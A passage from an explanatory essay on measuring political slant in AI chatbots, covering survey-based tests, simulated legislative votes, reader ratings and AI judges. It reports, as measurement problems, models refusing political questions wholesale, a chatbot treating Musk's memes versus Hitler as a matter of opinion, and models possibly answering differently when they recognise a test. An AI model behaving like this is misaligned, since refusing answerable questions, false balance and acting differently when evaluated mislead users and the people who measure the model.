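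Researchers can also compare the model's answers with those of real people instead of using a scoring key, as *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) explains. The midpoint then depends on which people they choose.

### ChatGPT and its imitation partisans

*More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023), an early and widely reported study, asked ChatGPT for its own answers to the 62 propositions and for the answers an average Democrat and an average Republican would give. The study repeated this 100 times with the propositions in random order and averaged the answers. It then tested how closely ChatGPT's default answers followed those of each imitated partisan across the propositions.

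The model's default answers resembled those it gave when imitating a Democrat. In versions for Britain and Brazil, they resembled the answers it gave as a Labour supporter and as a supporter of Lula, the Brazilian left's presidential candidate. Motoki and colleagues also had the model imitate radical partisans and answer questions with no political content, and concluded that the bias was real. But they compared the default answers with the model's own idea of a Democrat and a Republican. If the model caricatured Republicans, a moderate default answer would look far from the Republican one.

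The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, replied that the study had tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that did not run ChatGPT. When they put the same 62 propositions to ChatGPT, the GPT-4 version declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered five outright. The free version, GPT-3.5, declined 33 and answered 24. When they told the two versions to pick one of the listed options, both gave a direct answer about 80 percent of the time.

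They also reported a finding by Colin Fraser, who reversed the order in which the prompt asked for the Democrat's and the Republican's answers. The model's own answers then mostly agreed with the Republican's. This is the most damaging objection, because repeating a prompt 100 times can't reveal an error that the prompt causes every time. Fraser's result doesn't show that ChatGPT was neutral, and Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say it was. They argued that the bias that matters is in the answers people get in ordinary use, and outsiders had no data on those answers.

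### Forced choices, paraphrases and essays

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve earlier papers that had given language models the Political Compass Test, ten of which forced the models to choose an answer. When they tested ten models without forcing a choice, four never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one 76 percent of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

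Adding "or I will lose my job" to a forced-choice prompt got valid answers from GPT-3.5 but made the Llama 2 models stop giving them. Almost every version of the prompt failed to get valid answers from GPT-4. Forcing a choice therefore affects both which models a study can score and what they answer.

Small changes in wording also moved the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one when asked how it "perceives" each proposition, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state your opinion". This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the website placed them in 2020. But both models in the experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

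Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked the two models for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance on the proposition. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual answer on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 23. In every reversal, the model had agreed with the proposition in the multiple-choice test but disagreed in the free text. About two-thirds of the reversals on economic propositions moved to the right.

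The pattern looks more like acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire presents, than a real change of political position. A real change would probably have produced some reversals in both directions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues collected open answers alongside multiple-choice ones partly because of this bias. Acquiescence can shift a political score because the score depends on how many of the test's propositions happen to be worded in a left-wing or right-wing way.

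Newer models have shown much the same lean in tests, and some of the same instability. Debevc and colleagues gave eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families 300 versions of the test in 14 languages. Most models were left-libertarian on average, but their coordinates changed with the instruction, the language, the answer format and whether the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing.

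Other studies use American opinion surveys, which are more clearly linked to the parties. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave 43 models questions such as whether they favoured using the military to stop illegal border crossings. The models had to choose from five answers, including a neutral one, and a second prompt encouraged answers from models that might refuse. Most models leaned left or centre-left, and neither a model's size nor its openness predicted its lean well.

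### Placing models among members of Congress

Members of Congress vote on bills but don't take the Political Compass Test, so Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had language models vote on the same measures as Congress. The 2026 version of the study used 1,221 floor votes from 2007 onwards. They told each of 43 models to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, read a description of each bill, and choose yes, no or abstain.

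They combined these answers with the real votes of 1,327 legislators and analysed them with W-NOMINATE, a relative of the DW-NOMINATE method mentioned earlier. W-NOMINATE gives every voter one position on a map and every bill two, one for the outcome if it passes and one for the outcome if it fails. The method assumes that voters usually, but not always, choose the closer outcome. A computer adjusts all the positions to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, so nobody has to decide in advance which bills are liberal.

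For example, suppose the left supports three bills, and the points that divide yes from no votes on a single left-right line are −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Anyone to the left of a dividing point should vote yes on that bill. A model that votes no, yes, yes must be between −0.5 and 0, but no position fits a model that votes yes, no, yes. When many votes fit no position, the best compromise tends to be near the middle, where the map predicts either vote with little confidence. A central position can therefore indicate either moderate or erratic voting.

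Like the economists, the study uses legislators' votes as its benchmark. Aldahoul and colleagues have the models vote too, so they don't need citations or phrases to connect the models to Congress. But they have to assume that a hypothetical vote is comparable to a real one. A member of Congress knows who wrote the bill, what the party leadership wants and how voters at home may react, while the model has only a short description and nothing at stake. The study also doesn't examine the text the model would write about the bill.

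On the map's main dimension, Democrats and Republicans hardly overlap, and the models spread across most of the gap between them. GPT-5.4 was among the most conservative models. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, was among the most liberal, but its position is almost certainly noise. Its votes on bills were no more consistent than chance when the researchers shuffled the answer options, and a simpler count of agreement with each party in the 2023–24 Congress put it among the most Republican-leaning models.

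Aldahoul and colleagues also report that most models are very liberal on the map's second dimension, which they associate with civil rights. This claim is hard to evaluate because they link the upper end of that dimension to Republicans and place most models even higher than the Republicans.

### Positions by issue

The study's results by issue come from survey questions, not floor votes. The models answered 46 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, while pretending to be voters. Every model's overall score was on the Democratic side. The table shows some of the scores by issue, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican.

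| | Abortion | Climate | Gun control | Healthcare | Immigration | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Median voter* | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.02 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.33 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.70 | 0.37 | 1.05 | −0.21 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4 | −0.34 | −0.02 | 1.05 | −0.21 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
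| Mistral Large | −0.34 | −0.26 | 0.06 | −0.21 | −0.46 | 0.84 |

GPT-4o scored as liberal on every issue, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare and to the right of strong Republicans on gun control. Across all models and issues, about half of the scores were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

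Scores below zero are less extreme than they sound. Some strong Democrats dissent from their party on some questions, so anyone who always gives the liberal answer will score to the left of the average strong Democrat. Each issue also has only four to eight questions, so one different answer can change a score substantially. The healthcare score was exactly −0.21 for 32 of the 39 models in the full table, which suggests that those models all gave the same answers.

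The survey also found that, in three model families, the base models scored mostly near the centre, while the conversational models built on them scored close to strong Democrats. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, so their central scores don't mean that they took moderate positions.

### How consistent the positions are

Aldahoul and colleagues measured consistency by coding each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then computing the variance. If a share p of a respondent's answers are conservative, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 for a respondent who always takes the same side and 1 for an even split. For votes, they coded whether legislators and justices sided with their own party's majority or appointees, and whether models sided with the Republican or the Democratic majority. The last column of the table converts each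 variance into the share of answers on the less common side.

| Group | Variance | Share on the less common side |
|---|---|---|
| Models, survey questions | 0.60 | 18% |
| Strong partisans, survey questions | 0.61 | 19% |
| Median voter, survey questions | 0.79 | 27% |
| Models, bills in Congress | 0.66 | 21% |
| Members of Congress, bills | 0.19 | 5% |
| Models, Supreme Court cases | 0.99 | 45% |
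| Supreme Court justices, cases | 0.30 | 8% |

The models are about as consistent as strong partisans on survey questions, but far less consistent than members of Congress on bills. Aldahoul and colleagues say the models split about evenly between the parties on both bills and cases, and suggest that the text of a bill or case rarely makes its political direction obvious.

This explanation is plausible for court cases. For bills, a variance of 0.66 corresponds to siding with one party about 79 percent of the time, which is close to the 82 percent on the survey. Most of the contrast comes from the human comparison group, because members of Congress are much more loyal to their party than voters are. The coding is also awkward for bills that majorities of both parties supported, because a yes vote matches both parties.

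Aldahoul and colleagues switched off the randomness in the models' output, which may also make the models look more consistent than they are. Without randomness, a model that is slightly more likely to give the liberal answer to every question will give it every time.

Changing the prompt moderately affected the survey answers. Among the 33 models that answered at least half of the questions under every version, rewording the instruction changed roughly one answer in eight, judging by average agreement. Asking the model to answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter changed about one in five, and led several other models to refuse.

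### Votes in European parliaments and Swiss referendums

The same approach works outside the United States. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They showed the models only each motion's proposed action, because the preamble often argues for it. They used partial least squares, the technique Taddy identified in Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper index, to estimate how parties' votes relate to experts' ratings of those parties. They then applied that relation to the models' votes to place the models on the same scale.

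The models were mostly centre-left and agreed least with right-wing conservative parties. In the Netherlands, they were close to the progressive parties on economics but much less progressive on social questions. Most of the models, such as Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, were small or old, so erratic voting may have pulled some of them towards the middle.

Switzerland allows a direct comparison between stated principles and votes. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates also fill in, and had a smaller group, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, vote on 48 national referendums. The models generally agreed most with the left-wing parties on the questionnaire. When voting in the referendums, most of the smaller group agreed more with the centrist Die Mitte and the centre-right FDP.

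Barmettler's preferred explanation is that many models tend to reject change. Left-wing Swiss parties support new proposals more often than other parties, so a model that rejects most proposals will look less left-wing. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums, including 91 percent of those where yes was the progressive choice and 94 percent of those where yes was the conservative choice. This explanation fits Grok's result well, but only Grok and Mistral voted no so often.

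Some models may also have memorized the referendum results. GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler argues that memorization can't explain the move to the centre, because the result doesn't determine which party a vote agrees with. But if centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that has memorized the results will tend to agree with those parties. For the few models that could be checked, agreement with the outcome did not fall significantly in referendums held after the models' release, although the samples were small.

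Across the eight models with usable votes, a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how left-wing its votes were, but eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. The comparison excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused 98 percent of the referendum questions in their short German version, though it refused only 13 percent when given the full official text.

### The case for asking directly

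The main advantage of a questionnaire is that every model gets the same items, so a researcher can give them to a new model next year and compare the answers with today's. With free text, two models may write about different aspects of a topic, which would account for part of any difference in their scores. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on these grounds, but describes its results as positions on that test, not as unconstrained political reasoning.

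Survey questions also come with human answers for comparison. The Cooperative Election Study shows what share of Americans hold a given position and how strongly Democrats and Republicans differ on it. Phrase counts have such norms only for politicians and newspapers, not for ordinary people. Collecting 62 short answers also takes little effort, whereas Rozado needed thousands of texts from each model.

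Questionnaires also identify positions more clearly. An answer opposing the death penalty states a position, whereas phrase counts don show whether a text supports or rejects the phrases it contains. Chatbots' tendency to write formal English may push all their phrase scores to the left, but it doesn't affect a choice between "support" and "oppose". With enough questions, researchers can also see whether a model is, for example, liberal on healthcare but conservative on guns.

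*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) proposes showing the model a questionnaire that a real person has partly filled in and having it predict the next answer. Averaging these predictions over many people's questionnaires makes the results more stable and measures the model's lean relative to a human population, though predicting another person's answer is a different task from stating a position. Wording may matter less for rankings than for exact scores. Barmettler cites research by Sakhawat and colleagues in which differences between models explained over 90 percent of the variation in scores and differences in phrasing less than 2 percent.

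The main weakness of these tests is that few people use a chatbot to answer survey questions or cast votes. People usually ask for explanations, summaries and drafts, and a model that picks a side when told to may present both sides when it isn't. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) points out that survey questions are also easy to recognise as tests. A model may answer them differently for that reason. More questions or better averaging would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't fix either problem.

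### Left on one measure, neutral on another

A questionnaire and a text index can correctly give the same model different scores, because the questionnaire records which position the model states under instruction and the index records which words it uses in a task. Suppose a model is slightly more likely to agree than to disagree that the government should raise the minimum wage. If it has to choose and its answers are generated without randomness, it agrees every time and scores on the left. When asked to explain the debate for a newspaper, it sets out both parties' arguments in their own phrases and gets a neutral phrase score.

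A model that declines every survey question may also score zero, if the researcher counts refusals as the midpoint, and still use more Democratic phrases than Republican ones in its articles. Rozado's base models showed a similar pattern, though perhaps only because their quiz answers were incoherent.

Aldahoul and colleagues found a contrast of this kind when they gave models 1,019 political questions that real users had once asked ChatGPT. The models that took Democratic positions on the survey gave mostly neutral replies to these questions, and more of the rest were liberal than conservative. Three AI judges rated the replies, and the results cover the 883 questions for which all three gave valid ratings. By majority vote, the judges classed 80 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies as neutral, 18 percent as liberal and 3 percent as conservative. For Mistral Large 3, the figures were 64,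 30 and 6 percent. The judges often disagreed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Comparing models' stated positions with the slant of their wording, issue by issue, would show how closely the two are connected. Claude 4.6 Sonnet gave conservative answers on gun control and liberal ones on healthcare. If its stated positions carry over into its wording, its articles should lean further right on guns than on healthcare, relative to other models' articles on the same topics.

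## Checking the measures against readers, outlet ratings and AI judges

The same model can lean left on a questionnaire and look neutral in its articles, so researchers need to check whether a score reflects political slant or something else. They usually test whether an index agrees with a measure built from different data, and whether it puts sources of known leaning on the expected side. A stricter check is to vary something unrelated to politics, such as formality, and see whether the score stays the same. If the left-leaning newspapers in a sample wrote more formally than the right-leaning ones, an index that captured only formality would agree with outlet ratings. It would also place almost every chatbot on the left, because chatbots tend to write formally.

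The evidence that most chatbots lean left is fairly good because it comes from survey respondents, journalists and text indices alike, but the evidence on which chatbots lean most is much weaker.

### Six newspapers with two scores

Groseclose and Milyo scored outlets by their citations, and Gentzkow and Shapiro scored them by their phrases. Because the two methods use different data, agreement between their scores would support both. Nyhan compared the six outlets that appear in both studies and found a correlation of 0.36. The correlation rose to 0.94 when he left out the Wall Street Journal and fell to −0.90 when he left out the Washington Times instead.

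The correlation swings this much because four of the six papers have similar citation scores. USA Today, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the New York Times all score between 63 and 74. The Washington Times is 28 points to the right of this cluster and the Journal 11 points to its left. When a sample consists of a cluster and one distant point, the correlation mostly reflects where that point lies. Leaving out either the Journal or the Washington Times makes the other the only distant point. Both methods put the Washington Times on the right, but they disagree about the Journal.

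Groseclose argues for dropping the Journal because Gentzkow and Shapiro's automated searches may have picked up its conservative opinion pages. They may well have, since about a fifth of the matches that Gentzkow and Shapiro checked by hand were clearly or possibly opinion. But the searches covered the other papers too, and the case for dropping the Journal would be stronger if someone had recounted its news pages and shown that its score changed.

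Even without this problem, six outlets are too few to show much. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.36 in a sample of six runs from about −0.64 to 0.91. Even if the correlation were 0.5, it would take about sixteen outlets for the interval to exclude zero. Both methods do put the Washington Times to the right of four mainstream papers, which readers of those papers already knew.

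### Congressional phrases on television

Nyhan still recommended phrase counts as a better starting point than citations, but called for more research. Dutta and colleagues have since tested phrase counts on American television news. Three trained research assistants rated 250 transcript segments of about 800 words, or roughly five minutes of airtime, on a scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The researchers then compared the average ratings with three automated measures.

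One measure was a phrase index much like Gentzkow and Shapiro's. It used the 1,000 most partisan two-word phrases from congressional speeches in 2015 and 2016 to predict a speaker's DW-NOMINATE score, which comes from roll-call votes. Another measured how much a cable segment's vocabulary differed from that of the broadcast networks. For the last measure, GPT-4o scored each transcript from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative).

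| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's score | 0.92 |
| Vocabulary compared with broadcast news (224 cable segments) | 0.82 |
| Phrases from Congress | 0.23 |

The congressional index scored 0.85 on members of Congress whose speeches were not used to fit it. On a second set of television labels, from an earlier study, it scored 0.12, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the language patterns of Congress carry over poorly to television.

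The drop from 0.85 to 0.23 probably overstates the problem. A member's score drew on up to two years of speeches, while a segment lasts five minutes and may contain hardly any of the phrases. The phrase list also dated from 2015–16, but the broadcasts ran from 2013 to 2025, long enough for some phrases to become associated with the other side.

If the errors are random, averaging a hundred segments with the same true slant would raise the correlation from 0.23 to about 0.92. Averaging won't help if the errors are systematic, for example because television presenters use certain words for different reasons than legislators do. Rozado's phrase scores for whole outlets correlated at 0.80 with AllSides ratings, which suggests that much of the error is random, at least in written news.

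The vocabulary measure's score of 0.82 also shows that word counts can work on short texts if the comparison texts come from the same medium. But some of that success may come from the names of presenters and programmes in cable segments, since those names identify the station regardless of how slanted the language is.

This means that a congressional phrase score for a single chatbot answer is close to worthless. An average over thousands of answers could still be informative, but averaging would not remove errors that the answers share, such as the effect of formal English. Chatbot prose is probably closer to newspaper prose than to cable talk, so the phrases may work better on it than on cable. Researchers could test this by having people rate a few hundred of the responses in Rozado's data.

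### What American readers see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked the public to judge slant instead of using the indices. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The questions covered subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. They hid the models' names and showed the answers to survey respondents in pairs. Respondents said whether one answer, both or neither was biased, and then in which direction (Fox Business, *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*). 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments, about 18 each (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

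On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second largest. The average perceived slants for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

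OpenAI's o3 had an average score of −0.17, where negative numbers mean a slant towards the Democrats. Respondents saw it as leaning Democratic on 27 topics and as unslanted on three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and respondents saw it as leaning Democratic on six topics, leaning Republican on three and unslanted on 21. If each judgment counts as −1, 0 or +1, a score of −0.17 means that for every 100 judgments, 17 more found a Democratic slant than a Republican one. Many respondents must therefore have seen no slant in o3's answers or disagreed about its direction.

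The huge number of judgments makes these averages precise for the answers that respondents read, but not for politics in general, because the models answered only 30 questions. Adding respondents would not show how o3 answers questions outside that set.

Showing answers in pairs probably helped readers notice omissions. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable, and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Respondents saw the answer as left-leaning. A reader who saw only that answer might not think of the missing arguments, but a second answer could supply them. But the second answer may also affect how readers rate the first, since a mild lean can look neutral beside a strong one.

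The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. Readers, especially Republicans, then saw less slant, and they rated the answers as better. The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". It is hard to tell whether readers were responding to fairer arguments or to a more cautious tone. Researchers could test this by adding the cautious words to the original answers without changing the arguments.

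In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round covering the major models released by late summer 2025. All of them scored as noticeably left-leaning except Gemini, which was again the exception. This time Grok, which Elon Musk had promised to make politically neutral, scored furthest left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models, and Republicans saw a larger one throughout.

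Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers judged unslanted. Hall takes this as a sign that Americans prefer neutral answers to ones that support their views. This may be right, but if the same people rated both slant and quality, some may have been reluctant to describe an answer they liked as slanted.

### Perceived slant is another measure

Hall argues that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer, and that the public's perceptions are therefore the best standard available. Those perceptions are the right thing to measure if the question is whether Americans will trust a chatbot, but they are less suitable as a standard for correcting the other measures.

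The result depends on who does the rating. Suppose Republicans give a model an average score of −0.3 and Democrats −0.1. A sample with equal numbers of each gives −0.2, and one with three Democrats for every Republican gives −0.15. Both averages correctly describe how different audiences rate the same text.

Perceived slant also differs from slant in the formal definition, which assumes an unsuspecting reader. Suspicion can make a model less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The conversations corrected people's beliefs on average, but the correction was 28 percent smaller among those who had first read a short message saying the model was biased against their party than in a neutral control group. Slant that readers fail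 to notice could therefore influence them more than slant they report in a survey. The experiment also supports Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's decision to hide the models' names, because a model's reputation affects how people respond to it.

An answer that avoids taking sides can also be inaccurate or absurd. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it answered that this was for each person to decide. Hall told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant, and that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct. He and his colleagues chose topics that depend mainly on values, which reduces this problem in their results but limits where the method applies.

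### The Washington Post test and its replication

In June 2026, the Washington Post put 30 questions to each of six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent, although Grok also gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on what it calls conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50 percent of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent.

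The Post's instructions, which limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, strongly affected these numbers. Thirty words leave room for about one argument, so the test works much like a forced-choice questionnaire. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a replication that removed the restrictions one at a time.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
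|---|---|---|
| As published by the Post | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

With the Post's instructions, the replication gave results similar to the published ones, including 38.0 percent for Claude. The last row includes only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This rule excludes, for example, a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans would say no, so a chatbot that says no is not siding with the Democrats.

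The rule is sensible for measuring partisan slant, and the word limit is a serious flaw if the Post wanted to describe ordinary use. But the low figures in the last row also depend on a choice, because an answer counts as balanced if it mentions both sides. Under a stricter standard, 72.6 percent of the same GPT-5.5 answers showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side. Scoring the whole answer, including its evidence, framing and conclusion, put 67.4 percent left of centre, most of them moderately. On the same whole-answer scoring, 81.1 percent of Claude's answers were even-handed and 15.8 percent were centre-left.

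Depending on the measure, GPT-5.5 is one-sided in 16 percent of its answers or leans left in 67 percent of the same answers. A chatbot that lists the arguments on both sides and then always recommends the left-wing policy would pass the Post's test. But in every version, GPT-5.5 leans further left than Claude, and neither leans right overall.

The picture is less consistent when the comparison includes Rozado's ranking, which combined phrase counts with AI ratings and quizzes.

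| Test | Least slanted | Most left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado, chatbots from 2023 and 2024 | Gemma 1.1 2B, then Grok Beta | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, spring 2025 | Google's models | OpenAI's models, then xAI's |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, late summer 2025 | Gemini | Grok |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |

Gemini moves from one end of the ranking to the other, and Grok moves almost as far. Google may have changed its models after 2024, or Rozado's method may count something as slant that readers don't. The tests can't distinguish these explanations, because no two of them used the same set of models. Scoring one set of answers with phrase counts, reader ratings and the Post's categories would settle the question and cost much less than the original studies.

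### When one model judges another

Surveys of ten thousand people are expensive, so many researchers now have a language model read the text and rate its slant. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4o score 86,131 television segments, then trained a smaller program on half of those scores to rate the rest of their 3.5 million segments. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published studies of political bias in their models, using their own models as judges.

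The television study is strong evidence that an AI judge can recognise slant. GPT-4o agreed with individual human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. It did equally well on segments broadcast after its training data ended, so it was not relying on memory of the transcripts. Four other models, from xAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, also tracked the human ratings closely.

The study also partly checks whether features unrelated to politics affect GPT-4o's scores. After accounting for which party a segment praised, criticised or blamed, inflammatory language moved the score by only about one point out of 100, and a focus on facts barely moved it. An angry tone alone therefore doesn't seem to make GPT-4o rate a segment as more conservative. Its scores may still reflect the reputations of well-known presenters. Removing the names of people and stations from the transcripts would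 test this.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as slanted, a much less favourable result. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a result in between. On 100 chatbot answers, the average score from three AI judges had a correlation of 0.63 with the average rating from three volunteers. This was a hard sample because it came from the experimental condition in which the judges agreed with each other least.

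Part of the gap between 0.92 and 0.63 may come from the texts rather than the judges. Dutta and colleagues chose their 250 segments to cover GPT-4o's whole scale about evenly, so strongly partisan segments were much more common than on ordinary television. This tests the full range well, but it also raises the correlation. Suppose human ratings differ from the judge's scores by random errors with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the correlation will be about 0.92. If the texts are more alike and the scores have a standard deviation of only 10 points, the same errors will lower the correlation to about 0.64. Chatbot answers probably differ from one another far less than Fox News differs from MSNBC.

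A high correlation can also hide a constant error. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the public might put one text at −3 and another at +1. A judge whose neutral point is at −3 on that scale would score them 0 and +4. Its scores would correlate perfectly with the public's, but it would rate the left-leaning text as neutral. If the judge and the tested model learned from similar data, they could easily share that neutral point, and the test would then show no slant in the model. This circularity makes a company's grading of its own models hard to trust, however careful the study.

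An AI judge's errors need not favour the model being tested. In Dutta and colleagues' television study, Llama 4 Scout placed programmes somewhat further left than GPT-4o did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite pulled scores towards the centre and Grok 4.1 Fast pushed them towards the extremes. These differences hardly affected the comparisons between stations, but they matter for deciding whether a single chatbot is neutral, because a judge that places everything too far left would exaggerate a chatbot's left lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research by Hernandes and Corsi in which GPT-4 tended to place news sources slightly further left than people did.

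Using a judge from another company reduces the risk of self-grading. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests whether models treat countries differently in international conflicts, used Claude as the judge and tested no other Anthropic model. The researchers then rescored every pair of answers with a Chinese model, GLM-4.7, and had two people rate 50 pairs without seeing the AI scores. In a further check, they hid the countries' identities, which made little difference. Hiding identities would be harder with American parties, because a proposal to ban abortion or raise the minimum wage identifies its side without any names.

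The overlap was more direct in the LessWrong replication, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged answers from earlier models by the same two companies. Sol matched the Post's own labels in 178 of 180 cases, so choosing between "left", "right" and "both" seems easy enough for a model. Sol and Fable disagreed more often about answers that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence; Fable tended to count these answers as balanced. Rating an answer's overall lean requires many more such judgments, so those ratings need more human checking than the simple labels do.

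Human ratings of a random sample can correct an AI judge as well as test it. Suppose a judge labels 30 percent of 10,000 answers as left-leaning, and people then rate 100 of the answers, chosen at random. The judge labels 30 of those 100 as left-leaning and the people label 24, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 30 − 6 = 24 percent. If the judge and the people disagreed on 14 of the 100 answers, the margin of error is about seven points either way. The margin calculated from the judge's 10,000 labels alone would be misleadingly small, at less than one point.

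Dutta and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this idea to their analysis of rhetoric. Using GPT-4o's labels, they estimated that a segment that reinforced Republican viewpoints scored 17.1 points further right than one that didn't, with a standard error of 0.16. When they used the 250 human-rated segments to correct the labels, the estimate rose to 21.4 and its standard error rose about eighteenfold, to 2.8. The finding still held, but it was far less precise than it had appeared from the AI labels alone.

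The correction also reflects the raters' views. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their research assistants might share any liberal bias that GPT-4o has. The sycophancy study used three volunteers from the researchers' laboratory. Since Republicans and Democrats see different amounts of slant in the same chatbot answers, a validation sample for American politics should include raters from both parties and report each party's ratings separately.

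## Choosing the zero point

Researchers can tell which of two chatbots leans further left by scoring both on the same scale, because an error that shifts both scores equally doesn't change their order. Calling either chatbot biased also requires a baseline, the point on the scale that counts as zero slant. The indices don't include one, so researchers have to choose it, and reasonable choices can differ enough that the same model counts as left-leaning under one and right-leaning under another.

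Ranking sources by their distance from the centre also requires a zero point. Groseclose and Milyo put the centre at an adjusted ADA score of 50.1, which made Fox News' Special Report the fifth most centrist of their twenty outlets. With an alternative centre of 54.0, Special Report dropped to fifteenth. The outlets' order from left to right was the same in both cases.

### The average American voter

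Groseclose and Milyo wanted to compare news outlets with voters, but they only had scores for legislators. Congress doesn't represent voters evenly, because small states have as many senators as large ones and Washington, D.C. has no voting members. They therefore weighted each senator by state population, added imaginary members for Washington, and gave those members the most liberal score of each year. From 1995 to 1999, the adjusted Senate averaged 49.9 and the House 50.2, which gave a centre of 50.1.

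Groseclose and Milyo used means because so few legislators are near the middle that the median is unstable. The median senator scored 58.2 and the median House member 40.6. PBS NewsHour scored 55.8, which put it to the right of the median senator and well to the left of the median House member.

Elections also move the centre. The alternative value of 54.0 comes from the Congresses of 1975 to 1994, before Republicans gained 52 House seats in a single election. An outlet with a constant score of 52 would have leaned right by the earlier standard and left by the later one. Eighteen of the twenty outlets are left of centre by either standard, so the study's main finding holds, but its advice to readers depends more on the choice of centre. The New York Times is 2.3 times as far to the left of 50.1 as Special Report is to the right, so Groseclose and Milyo suggest spending twice as much time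 on Special Report as on the Times to get a balanced view. The ratio is only 1.4 when measured from 54.0.

A baseline that moves with Congress can be useful. If events make liberal think tanks look more credible and moderates in Congress cite them more, an outlet also has to cite them more to stay at zero. But moderates may also change what they say because of party strategy, and that would move the baseline too.

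Using American voters to set the zero point is a choice. Groseclose and Milyo acknowledge that Senator Lieberman might look centrist or even right-leaning by world standards, in which case nearly all of their outlets would lean right. They preferred an American centre because the outlets' customers were mainly American. This is a good reason when measuring the CBS Evening News, but a weaker one for a chatbot with users all over the world.

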